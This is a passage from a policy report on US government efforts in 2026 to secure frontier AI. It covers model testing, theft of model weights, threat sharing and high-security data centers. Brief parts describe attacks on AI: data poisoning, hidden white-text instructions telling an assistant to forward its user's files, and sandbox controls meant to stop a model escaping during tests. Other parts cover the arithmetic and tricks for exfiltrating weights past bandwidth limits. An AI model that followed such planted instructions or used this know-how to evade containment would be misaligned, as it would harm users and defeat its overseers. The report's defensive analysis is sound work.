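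Security testers need companies to be frank with them. The Atlantic Council article warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if that information can lead to enforcement. The warning is reasonable, although the report that set off the Fable shutdown came from Amazon, not from a government test. The article recommends putting CAISI in charge of evaluations because CAISI works under public agreements. It also recommends letting the Commerce Department restrict a model only after CAISI has made a written finding against that model.

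### The framework that the White House kept private

The order gave agencies until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. They met the deadline, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor reported that those companies and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing on August 4, so the first three may have seen only the draft before then.

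OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the companies at the briefing, according to Forlini (2026), a reporter at Fortune. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the attending companies had agreed to the arrangement. These reports are the best available evidence of who joined, but agreeing to a proposal at a meeting is a weaker commitment than signing a document, and the White House has not published a list of participants.

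The White House has not published the framework. It planned to give the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Much of what outsiders know about the contents comes from unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They said the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, and only if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release instead of early versions.

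The secrecy drew complaints. Semafor pointed out that companies left out of the briefing would have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported that in September a coalition of groups from the left and right called for the framework's publication, and noted that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still private on September 10. It was still private on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders still didn't know, including which models it covers. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces are not independent criticism.

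There appears to be no public record of any particular model going through the finished framework. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 are the best-known cases of government intervention, but both came before the framework was finished. Companies may well have submitted models since August without announcing it.

A separate accord between the White House and the industry may eventually bring more outside scrutiny. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). However, model safety is a different subject from theft, and an auditor could approve a model's behavior without checking who can copy it.

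### What testing can do about theft

A company could fix every flaw that government testers at CAISI find in its products and still lose its best model to an employee who copies it onto a hard drive. The accounts of the 2025 tests describe work on ChatGPT Agent and on safeguards against misuse, but no checks on where the companies store their weights, whom they hire or who can enter their buildings. Better filters don't help once a model is stolen, since the thief can run it without them.

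One reply is that spies can use a product to reach confidential information. ChatGPT Agent's users include people with confidential work, and a spy who hijacked their agents might get documents without entering OpenAI's network. AI companies' own engineers also use agents, so a weakness in one could conceivably expose the company's code or research notes.

Testing can also show the government which models most need protection. If the NSA learns that an unreleased model is exceptionally good at hacking, it can expect foreign spies to want the model, look for signs of a spying operation, and warn the developer. But when the NSA director designates a model as covered, the order gives the developer no new duty to guard its own copy and gives no agency a new duty to help.

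Regular testing might also build relationships that help in an emergency, since a security chief who has worked with government testers for a year knows whom to call when something looks wrong. CAISI's frequent leadership changes made it a poor place to build such relationships in 2026. The testing made some products safer, but there is little sign that it made the models harder to steal.

### Government access as a new target

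Early access could make theft easier, since a spy who can't get into the company might try the agency testing its model. US intelligence agencies have lost hacking tools before. In 2016 and 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published tools taken from the NSA, and North Korean hackers used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, gave a large collection of the agency's tools to WikiLeaks. A model like Mythos would be at least as attractive to thieves. The versions that testers receive may also have fewer safeguards than the public ones, so a thief would have fewer to remove.

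The order subjects government access to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. This is the order's only mention of insiders, and it concerns people who gain access through the government's review, whereas the Action Plan's warning concerned insiders at the companies.

According to the people who spoke to Axios, the framework limits which employees can use a model during the 30 days and requires high-security storage and detailed access logs. Limiting access reduces the number of people a foreign service could recruit, and logs make it easier to find a culprit, though usually after the damage is done. Asking for models shortly before release also helps, because a spy would have less time to exploit a model while it is still secret. But officials from several agencies will take part in the reviews, which adds people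 and probably computers to protect.

Keeping the model at the company would be safer still. The order uses the word "access", which could mean that officials send questions to a model running on the developer's machines. But the reported storage rules suggest that agencies expect to hold at least some copies themselves. They have a reason to want copies, because running a classified benchmark on a company's computers could reveal the test questions to people without clearances.

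Outsiders can't tell how well any of these protections work, because CAISI's May announcement does not explain how the center guards the models it receives and the August framework is private. The government has good reason to hide the details of storage sites and monitoring from foreign spies, but they would seem to gain less from knowing whether it keeps copies of the models or how soon it must delete them.

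## Secure-by-design standards and the sharing of threat information

The government depends on AI products as well as testing them, so the Action Plan also asked for documents on securing the government's own AI and for a center to spread warnings about attacks. Neither was meant mainly for AI companies, but they face many of the same attacks and could use the same defenses.

### Three ways to attack an AI system

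The plan groups several attacks together as "adversarial inputs". They work at different stages of a model's life, so they call for different defenses.

Data poisoning happens during training, and the damage is hard to spot. A system trained on doctored satellite photographs to overlook one kind of missile launcher may work normally on everything else, so nobody has much reason to look for a problem.

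Privacy attacks extract information from a finished model. If an agency trains a chatbot on its case files, someone with no right to read the files might ask it to complete the sentence "The informant in the port case is" and get a real name.

An adversarial input, in the narrower sense, fools a trained model in use. A pattern painted on the roof of a military truck might make an image-recognition system identify the truck as a school bus. For a language model, the equivalent is often a hidden instruction, such as a command in white text on a white page for an AI assistant to forward its user's files.

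### The Defense Department's toolkits

The plan told the Defense Department to keep refining its existing guides. The main ones come from the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the military's adoption of AI. The office launched a version for generative AI in December 2024, according to its *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024).

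A toolkit of this kind is mostly a questionnaire. For example, an officer in charge of a chatbot for ordering spare parts would answer questions about what could go wrong, and the toolkit would link to tools for dealing with each risk. Johnson (2025), who heads the department's Responsible AI team, presented its features in September 2025. Users could filter the questions by role, and a rapid version showed only the most essential ones. The slides also listed more automation, extra versions for particular uses, and links to outside standards such as NIST's framework for managing AI risks.

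The toolkit's web page uses the "Department of War" name, so the department has edited the page at least slightly since the plan. CDAO describes the toolkit there as a "Minimum Viable Product" and promises continuous updates. Since the plan only said to "continue to refine" the guides, almost any edit would count as compliance. There is little public evidence that the edits made military AI harder to attack, which matters more than compliance.

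The Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, reports that a January 2026 strategy emphasized speed. The strategy also clarified that Responsible AI, as the department uses the term, now involves using models free of company usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. This affects which military tasks a model will perform, but does not stop an adversary from poisoning the model.

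GAO also found that CDAO had trouble with staffing and coordination across the department, which had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. In August 2025, a month after the plan came out, the department moved the office down a level, so its head now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary of defense.

### Directive 505 and the assurance standard

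The plan was more specific about the intelligence agencies. It told the Director of National Intelligence to publish a standard on AI assurance, which means checking that an AI system is reliable and secure enough to use. The standard would come under Intelligence Community Directive 505, the agencies' general policy on AI. Avril Haines, President Biden's intelligence director, signed that directive three days before leaving office. The Trump administration kept it, with technical amendments to reflect the president's orders on diversity programs and gender.

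ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers AI that the intelligence agencies develop, buy or use, and AI that others use on their behalf. Several of its rules bear on the three attacks:

- Each agency must judge whether an AI system could reveal classified data that it has been exposed to. If so, everything the system produces normally takes the highest classification of any of that data. A chatbot trained on thousands of ordinary documents and one top secret file would then give top secret answers, even about the cafeteria. Staff may choose a different marking for a particular answer.
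- Agencies must keep track of where their models came from, enter them in a central registry and test them for unexpected changes in performance. If one agency found a poisoned model, the registry could help it work out who else was using it.
- Staff may use malicious techniques against their own agency's AI, for instance to test it, only if the agency's chief AI officer approves beforehand.

Under these rules, each agency decides how often to test, and the directive does not specify which attacks a system must withstand. A standard on assurance would presumably settle such questions. The directive already lets the intelligence community's chief AI officer issue standards, so the plan did not need to create a new power.

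ODNI had probably not issued the standard by the spring of 2026. In March, Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reported that the office was still developing a policy framework and standards to speed up AI adoption. The article does not mention an assurance standard. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, an archived list, shows a standard under the directive on citing sources but none under Directive 505, though this is weaker evidence because the office no longer updates the page. ODNI could also have circulated a standard inside the agencies without posting it, although the plan called for it to be published.

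Any standard drafted before June 2026 would have needed changes anyway. Directive 505 requires the agencies to base their risk rules on National Security Memorandum 25, which Biden issued in October 2024. Trump's NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum and "associated guidance", so the directive now refers to minimum safeguards that the president has withdrawn.

### What NSPM-11 added

Trump signed NSPM-11 on June 5, 2026. It gave the subject what the Action Plan had not, namely deadlines. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders three documents on the security and governance of the government's own AI:

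| Document | Who writes it | Deadline | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance policy for AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director | September 3, 2026 | The authors issue it |
| Strategy and guidance setting baseline AI security practices | Director of National Intelligence, Defense Department and NSA | October 3, 2026 | Four senior White House officials review it before publication |
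| Standard methods for testing and verifying AI | Defense Department, through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence | October 3, 2026 | Two senior White House officials review it before publication, "where appropriate" |

National security systems are roughly the computers that handle classified information or run military and intelligence operations. The governance policy must specify how agencies will implement it and report on it, and it should stay as close as possible to the rules for ordinary government AI.

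The October date is the deadline for submitting drafts for review, and the review itself has no deadline. The testing methods may also be classified. The lack of a public document therefore would not prove that the agencies missed a deadline.

The baseline practices come closest to the plan's idea of secure-by-design AI. In the memorandum, the White House defines AI security as protecting systems "from design through deployment", including the chips, training data and models. That definition would cover both a poisoned dataset and a stolen set of weights.

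In the plan, "assurance" mostly meant protection against hostile inputs. NSPM-11 has since added that no "commercial entity or adversary" should be able to switch off, degrade or secretly change AI that the armed forces depend on. The government now treats the company that sells a model as a possible threat, as it does foreign enemies. An army can reasonably worry about losing a tool in the middle of a war, but an AI developer might be less willing to discuss its own weaknesses with a customer that sees it this way.

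### How an information sharing center works

Suppose a bank's staff discover that someone has been sending them fake invoices with malicious software attached. The bank reports this to its information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). Analysts there remove the bank's name, work out which addresses and files the attacker used, and send the details to the other members, who can then block the same attack, perhaps within hours. The government may add what it knows.

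Sharing threat information works well for attacks that many organizations are likely to face. It depends on companies being willing to admit they have been attacked, which lawyers often advise against because the company might face lawsuits or questions from regulators. Competitors who exchange information also have to consider antitrust law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies some legal protection when they share details of threats.

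Congress has extended that law for short periods. One extension ran only until January 30, 2026, and the think tank FDD (2026) called for a long-term renewal. In November the law was about to expire again, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), citing a Reuters report. A security chief deciding whether to set up a permanent exchange with rivals can't be sure the protection will still exist next year.

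Homeland Security has also weakened the legal protection for companies that share threat information. In July 2026, CISA set up ANCHOR-CI, a framework of councils where companies and officials can discuss threats to critical infrastructure (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). It replaced a council that had shielded participants from liability. The new framework does not, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's security chief, said industry leaders had relied on those protections to speak candidly.

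### What became of the AI-ISAC

IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using existing centers rather than creating a new organization for the AI-ISAC. As the information technology industry's own center, IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in this approach, but the idea has some merit. A hospital whose diagnostic AI starts behaving strangely already has an ISAC to call and may not want to join another.

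An organization called AI-ISAC launched in October 2025. Its *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) advertised a webinar with two former Homeland Security officials. AI-ISAC appears to be a private body, not the center that the plan ordered.

The government's version was still under discussion on February 3, 2026, more than six months after the plan. According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026), Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said at an industry event that there was an "ongoing policy dialogue" about it and told reporters he knew of no completion date. Cybersecurity Dive gave a more upbeat account of the talk, in which Andersen said the administration wanted to "get that relationship right".

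The center's purpose may have shifted by then, although the evidence is weak. In the plan, it was meant for power companies, hospitals and other owners of critical infrastructure. Cybersecurity Dive described it as a center "for the AI industry" that would improve the industry's ties with the government, and Andersen spoke at a conference about supporting "this industry". If officials now intend this, the AI-ISAC would be much closer to what Anthropic requested in its submission.

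By the autumn, the White House had set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force to carry out its accord with six AI developers, according to Daws (2026), *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. CISA, the agency with the most experience of warning private companies, was "nowhere to be seen" in it, according to Geller (2026), *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. Experts in Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) warned that CISA's absence could make the group struggle in its dealings with infrastructure operators.

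EconoTimes reported that on November 12 the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. Much of the AI-ISAC's purpose was to encourage operators to share what they know about AI threats. If it had already been active, officials would probably have discussed how to use it, so it seems unlikely to have been doing much by then.

### Homeland Security's guidance

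The plan also called for guidance on threats specific to AI, and for agencies to share known vulnerabilities through existing channels. CISA (2025) had set out one such channel in a playbook published in January 2025, six months before the plan. The playbook explained how companies and agencies could voluntarily share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, what legal protections applied, and what CISA would do with a report. An AI company that found an intruder could have used this channel without waiting for the plan or an ISAC.

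On October 16, 2026, a group of federal agencies led by CISA and the NSA published the advice most relevant to frontier developers. This voluntary guidance covers sandboxes, the isolated computer environments in which developers test new models. The agencies urged developers to strengthen the controls so that a model can't escape during a test. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, described it as the government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes.

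This guidance applies to a developer's own computers, unlike most of the documents in this section. It is mainly meant to stop a model that misbehaves, but a well-sealed sandbox may also help a little against theft, because an intruder can't remove the model through a connection that the developer has closed. An engineer with permission to copy the weights could still do so, however strong the sandbox was.

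### The Treasury's clearinghouse

Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order that also created the voluntary review of powerful models, directed the Treasury to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse by July 2. The clearinghouse is for finding software flaws and getting them patched, while the AI-ISAC is for warning people about threats to AI systems. The two are easy to confuse because both share security information and involve AI.

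Suppose an AI model finds a flaw in a program that thousands of organizations use to send files. The program's maker has to write a patch and the users have to install it, ideally before attackers find the same flaw. A clearinghouse can speed this up. An AI company that uses the program becomes safer, just as a hospital or bank would.

Suppose instead that the NSA learns a foreign intelligence service has offered money to two engineers at an AI company. The company needs to know quickly, but hardly anyone else should, because the spies might notice that they had been discovered and the NSA might lose its source. A clearinghouse for software flaws has no role here because there is nothing to patch, and even a well-run AI-ISAC would be a poor choice because it exists to tell many members at once. The warning has to go directly to the company, through the sort of contact that NSPM-11 separately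 told the NSA and other agencies to develop.

A clearinghouse also needs protection, since its list of unfixed flaws would be as tempting to spies as Anthropic's backlog from Mythos.

### How much of this protects an AI company

Most of the secure-by-design work covers only the government's own systems. NSPM-11 has the broad aim of protecting "America's most critical AI systems", but the baseline practices apply to the "national security enterprise". The White House defines that as the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. It does not include a developer's research computers, even if they hold a critical model.

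Directive 505 calls for procedures to share information when a contractor's AI system shows security risks, but it requires sharing only within the intelligence community and with the Defense Department. An agency that discovered a flaw in a company's model could therefore comply without telling the company. The agency would often want the company to fix the flaw, though, so the gap may matter less than it seems.

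Contracts are the most promising way for the government's standards to spread. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly violate its policies, which include rigorous security measures. A company that has to secure its model for the military might protect the commercial version the same way, since maintaining two systems is expensive. But it could also build a separate, well-guarded copy for the government and leave the commercial version unchanged.

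No federal agency is formally assigned to help protect the AI industry, which makes sharing threat information harder. An August 2026 report called for the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure and put CISA in charge of helping to protect its models and data centers (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). This would give AI companies access to a range of federal services. Several groups had asked for much the same thing before the plan, but the White House has since moved in another direction. In October it gave its AI policy work to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). This could help counter espionage, because the official who coordinates the agencies that track foreign spies now also deals with the AI companies.

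Daws reported that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards. Clayton once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees a similar body for stockbrokers. The approach matches the September accord. Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

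Under voluntary guidance, the first developer to tighten its security puts itself at a disadvantage. An industry body could solve this problem by binding all the leading developers to the same rules, so that they all slow down together. Its success would depend largely on whether it could punish members that broke the rules and whether its standards covered theft. The task force was still discussing standards for developers in mid-November.

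## High-security data centers and classified computing

The Action Plan called for security standards that would protect data centers serving the military and intelligence agencies from the most capable foreign states. The White House also wanted agencies to run more of their AI on classified computing, meaning systems approved to hold secret government information.

### RAND's five security levels

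Most discussions of the subject use a scale that RAND published in 2024 after interviewing 32 experts. RAND defined each level by the attackers it should usually stop:

| Level | Attackers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | A hobbyist trying common passwords on many companies |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | A skilled hacker looking for any easy victim |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A disgruntled engineer |
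| 4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | An agency that can run more than 100 such operations a year |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A state that spends years and a huge budget on one company |

Each level includes the measures of those below it. A company at Level 2 guards its data centers and keeps its weights off employees' laptops, but it is still vulnerable to insider threats. At Level 3, it lets fewer people access the weights and requires them to use software that hinders copying. Level 4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave.

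RAND described these lists of measures as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". IST's industry group, the SL5 Task Force, has been trying to write a standard for Level 5 since March 2025. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), one of the group's leaders, said it had about 40 people. By the following spring, its technical side alone had 100, including security engineers from the frontier developers.

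Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the task force's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026. They thanked OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former NSA cybersecurity director for their help, though those people may not endorse all of it. The draft focuses on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips.

### Inside a Level 5 data center

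In a data center that follows the draft, the building is the first obstacle to a foreign intelligence agency trying to steal a model's weights. Every computer with a connection to the weights sits in a room with unbroken walls, floor and ceiling, and no windows unless safety codes require them. The room has radio shielding because computers give off faint radio signals that can reveal what they are doing. People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that prevents anyone from slipping in behind an employee. Wireless devices are banned. Much of this comes from the intelligence agencies' rules for rooms where they handle secrets, which date from 2010.

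The agency could try to recruit an employee instead. Under the draft, the company sorts its staff into five levels of sensitivity, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at each level. Only people at the top level can enter the protected rooms without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Critical operations on the weights also need approval from two people, so bribing one engineer would not be enough.

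However, a company can't investigate its staff as thoroughly as the government can. Thiergart and colleagues call their system the strongest feasible private version of a security clearance, but they are unsure it would be good enough against a foreign state. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also limit how closely employers can monitor employees.

A third approach is to tamper with the chips before they arrive. An attacker who altered a chip during manufacturing could bypass every other protection. The draft calls for companies to vet their suppliers, inspect critical parts with X-rays and electrical tests, and use AI chips that accept only firmware (the basic software built into a device) signed by the manufacturer. Inspection might miss a tiny change to a complicated chip, so it also matters who made the chip and where.

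The whole network is air-gapped, meaning it has no link to outside networks. It contains smaller zones called weight enclaves, which hold the model's weights and the chips that use them. Each enclave must fit within one building, and every program must pass testing and be digitally signed before it runs there. Engineers can experiment more freely in the rest of the network, where they can send the model questions but can't read its weights.

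Encrypting stored weights is routine, but a chip has to decrypt them to compute with them, and someone who controls the server might copy them then. Confidential computing, for which Anthropic had wanted standards, keeps the decrypted weights inside the chip, out of reach of the server's other software and its administrators. Current chips don't do this well enough for Level 5. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the server's main processor for part of the protection, and chipmakers' security claims generally exclude physical attacks.

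Administrators need special attention because they maintain the systems that detect theft, and one who can delete logs could copy the weights and erase the evidence. RAND therefore calls for hardware protection of the logs from Level 4 upward. The SL5 draft adds tamper-evident logs for the AI chips and calls for the closest monitoring of the people with the most access.

### How long a theft would take

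The limit on outgoing data is the simplest of these defenses. It relies on a model's weights being far larger than its answers. RAND wrote in 2024 that the weights of frontier models could take up terabytes and would probably grow.

Take a file of 2 terabytes, which is 16 trillion bits. The time needed to send it is its size divided by the speed of the connection:

| Speed of the connection | Time to send 2 terabytes |
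|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5 years |

At 1 megabit per second, a thief with sole use of the connection would need about six months to steal a model, and the company might well have a better one by then. The same connection can carry roughly 20,000 words of English per second, which is plenty for a research team. The limit is built into hardware, so it slows even a theft that nobody notices.

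A thief could first shrink the file by storing each number less precisely. This might cut the file to a quarter of its size, with some loss of quality, and the theft would then take 46 days. The company would need to account for this when setting its limit. Thiergart and colleagues give no figure and list the right threshold as an open question.

The limit also does not stop people from removing data in other ways. Two terabytes fit on a drive small enough to hide in a pocket, so the building needs searches and the two-person rule. Training methods are a bigger problem, because a 50-kilobyte note explaining one would pass through the connection in less than half a second.

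A popular product can't operate under such a tight limit either. If 100 million people shared the 1-megabit connection, each would get about 17 words a day. The design therefore suits models that a company uses internally. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company close to automating AI research. They expect such a company to earn more from what its models discover than from selling access to the models.

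### Whether anyone can build one yet

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) concluded that Level 5 data centers for running finished models could be built with proven technology. The design relies on strict separation between parts of the system and on data diodes, devices that let data through in only one direction. Some critical components would be mathematically proven to work as intended. These sites would have limited connectivity, fixed software and little physical access, so RAND recommends them only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It also urged detailed design work and prototypes, which suggests that a working site is still some way off.

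This tradeoff suits the data centers the Action Plan calls for. An intelligence agency can accept software that rarely changes if the alternative is exposing its sources.

Training a new model under Level 5 security is much harder because researchers constantly change their code and companies increasingly train one model across several data centers at once. The SL5 draft requires any transfer between enclaves that exceeds the outgoing limit to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training across distant sites infeasible and have asked for ideas.

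The task force wants frontier developers to be able to reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. This may be too late, because the draft cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated AI researchers by 2028, which is the situation the standard is meant for.

Companies also can't get some of the best tools without government help. Only the government and its contractors can get the strongest network encryptors, which the NSA certifies, or use a Defense Department program for buying chips from trusted factories. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national program to develop the missing hardware, software, facilities and personnel security. Nevo wants both the government and industry to have the option of Level 5 if it becomes strategically important.

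### What the agencies have published

Most of the agencies responsible for the new data center standards took part in a workshop on July 22 and 23, 2026, according to the agenda (NIST, 2026). An official from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gave the opening remarks, and Defense Department staff led several sessions. The talks included one from CAISI on a framework for data center security standards, one from RAND on a Level 3 standard, and two from the SL5 Task Force. Interest in a Level 3 standard makes sense because criminals and insiders threaten far more data centers than a billion-dollar state operation does.

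Four days after the workshop, NIST opened a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) to public comment. The draft, which cites the Action Plan's call for standards, is preparation for a standard. It describes threats and possible solutions but sets no requirements that an inspector could check. For instance, it mentions that some high-security sites can limit the speed of their connections but doesn't recommend a speed.

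The draft treats insiders as a critical risk and counts AI agents as insiders, since an agent may have the same access as an employee. It recommends confidential computing, extensive logging and human approval for the most serious actions. It covers only the computers, and Guo and Tomlinson leave the site, the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff to a related project.

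By law, NIST's standards do not apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for those systems approve. By default, then, NIST's guidance would not cover the data centers that the plan was about, and the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies would have to adopt it or write their own.

There are older rules to build on, including the intelligence agencies' building rules and the Defense Department's requirements for cloud services that hold secret data, and the SL5 draft uses both. Still, a year after the plan came out, Guo and Tomlinson wrote that AI data center security lacked established standards and best practices. NIST had made a real start by then, but the new standards the plan called for had not yet been published.

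### The NSPM-11 roadmap

The June 2026 memorandum NSPM-11 went further than the plan. Section 4(b) gave the president's science adviser and budget director 90 days, until September 3, to draw up a roadmap with the Defense Department, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA. The roadmap must ensure that every national security agency has enough advanced computing.

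The White House says the roadmap "should include" both the commissioning of advanced AI computing facilities with suitably high security and an AI test range for national security. The test range would presumably let the military try out AI systems under realistic conditions before relying on them. The Action Plan had already recommended something similar, a "virtual proving ground" at the Defense Department for AI and autonomous systems.

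Section 4(b) of the memorandum orders only a roadmap for high-security computing facilities and depends on Congress for funding. It doesn't specify how many facilities there should be, how secure they must be, or who will run them. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) therefore overstates the memorandum's effect when it describes it as "driving the buildout" of these facilities. Section 4(b) also doesn't require the White House to publish the roadmap, and a detailed public list of future classified sites would help foreign spies.

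The memorandum also gave the Defense Department, the Energy Department, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence until October 3 to start exchanges through which agencies share data and models across several secure networks. Sharing avoids paying for the same work twice, but it could make security harder because each extra copy of a model must be protected.

### Classified computing at the Energy Department

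The Energy Department has extensive experience with classified computing because its laboratories simulate nuclear weapons on classified supercomputers. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer that Los Alamos National Laboratory was moving to a classified network. Six months later, the Action Plan recommended more work of this kind.

The Department of Energy's biggest AI program is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. It is meant to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a single platform for AI research. The order requires the platform to follow the applicable rules on classification, supply chains and cybersecurity, and it requires the department to vet outside users. These requirements are sensible but general, and they don't set a specific level of protection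 against a foreign state.

NSPM-11 expanded the Genesis Mission's role in national security by directing the energy secretary to use it to develop AI for that work, including through partnerships with private companies. The platform will need strong internal barriers to restrict secret work to a few people while keeping civilian science open to many. The work was at an early stage in July 2026, when an Energy Department official spoke at the NIST workshop about building the platform's "Minimum Viable Product".

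In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge and Savannah River, for private companies to build AI data centers and power plants. A company building there might benefit from the existing fences and guards, which would help against a break-in but not against a compromised chip or a stolen password.

### The defense act's rules for AI suppliers

Congress has gone further than the White House in one respect, by ordering binding security rules for companies. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, requires the Defense Department to develop a framework for the physical security and cybersecurity of the AI it acquires, and then to write that framework into its contracting rules. The law covers any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such AI under an agreement with the department.

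AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) defines the AI it covers to include a system's weights, source code, training data and training methods. The strictest requirements, for the most capable systems, must provide protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems.

Such a broad definition could affect a company's commercial business. If the department buys a special version of a chatbot that is also sold to the public, the two versions may share nearly all their weights, so guarding only one would make little sense. But a company could argue that the department had bought access to a model and had not "acquired" the model itself. The law doesn't settle the question, and it directs the department to tailor its requirements narrowly.

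The list of risks that the framework must cover includes theft and insider threats, but it describes insider threats as risks "posed to and by the workforce of the Department of Defense". A corrupt engineer at an AI company is not part of that workforce. The department could still write rules about such engineers, because the list is only a minimum and the framework must cover all relevant aspects of security.

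Congress told the department to build on its existing cybersecurity certification for contractors as far as possible. That certification may be of limited use, since RAND lists its top tier among the measures for Level 3.

The law sets no deadline for the framework. It required only that the department update the defense committees in Congress on its progress within 180 days, by June 16, 2026. In January, *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, treated the framework as still to be developed. Companies have no new duties under section 1513 until the department finishes the framework and changes its contracting rules.

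A neighboring provision, section 1512, requires a security policy for the AI that the department itself uses, covering dangers such as counterfeit parts, data poisoning and unauthorized access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. A report on threats and security measures was due by August 31, 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*.

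### Is high security worth the delay?

Section 1513 also requires the department to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development against the benefits of better security. That is the right comparison, although nobody has good numbers for it. A hypothetical example shows what the result depends on.

Suppose strict security slows a company's research by 10 percent, so it loses about five weeks of progress a year. Suppose also that its best model is six months ahead of any in China, and that a theft would wipe out this lead. If the lead is all that matters, the security is worthwhile when it prevents a theft that would otherwise have had more than about a one in five chance of happening that year.

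Several things could change the result. A thief who gets the weights doesn't get the skills to build the next model, so the company would regain some of its lead, which makes security less valuable. But a stolen model might help someone carry out a cyberattack, and that harm doesn't depend on who is ahead. The calculation also differs between the company and the country, because an American competitor with weaker security would gain five weeks on the company.

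Security also conflicts with the demand for computing power. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that ordinary monitoring techniques may not keep up with the volume of data in an AI data center. It adds that shutting down part of a site to contain an intruder wastes expensive computing time, so a manager who sees an ambiguous warning may be tempted to wait. An analysis by the firm Lava Labs, reported in the trade publication SecurityWeek, found that the shortage of AI chips often leads new data centers to use less suitable processors with weaker isolation.

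AI data centers are also at risk of sabotage. The American Security Project stresses the need to keep them running, because important services increasingly depend on them and an enemy might try to disable them. Guards, inspected parts and isolated networks help against both sabotage and theft, which strengthens the case for paying for them.

The best security level probably differs between models. Level 5 is hard to justify for a model that millions of people use and that competitors will match in a few months, but much easier to justify for an unreleased model that can do AI research or find serious software flaws on its own.

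### Whether the standards would spread

The government's standards would do far more for AI companies if they spread to commercial training sites. Hardware is probably the most likely route. If the Defense Department demands chips that keep weights encrypted during use, chipmakers have a reason to develop them and can then sell the same chips to everyone. Such features take years to design, so the government would have to demand them early.

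Any company could also adopt NIST's guidance voluntarily. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the SL5 draft as additions to NIST's widely used catalog of security controls, so companies that already follow the catalog can see what they would have to add. NSPM-11 separately offers willing companies help with data center security, partly through the NSA.

Buildings will be harder to change because shielded rooms and sealed walls have to be designed in from the beginning, and many developers rent their data center space. Guo and Tomlinson describe a "trust dilemma" in shared data centers, where customers want privacy for their data, developers want to protect their weights, and the operator has to guard against harmful code from either. A developer that wanted Level 5 would need the operator, and perhaps the other tenants, to agree.

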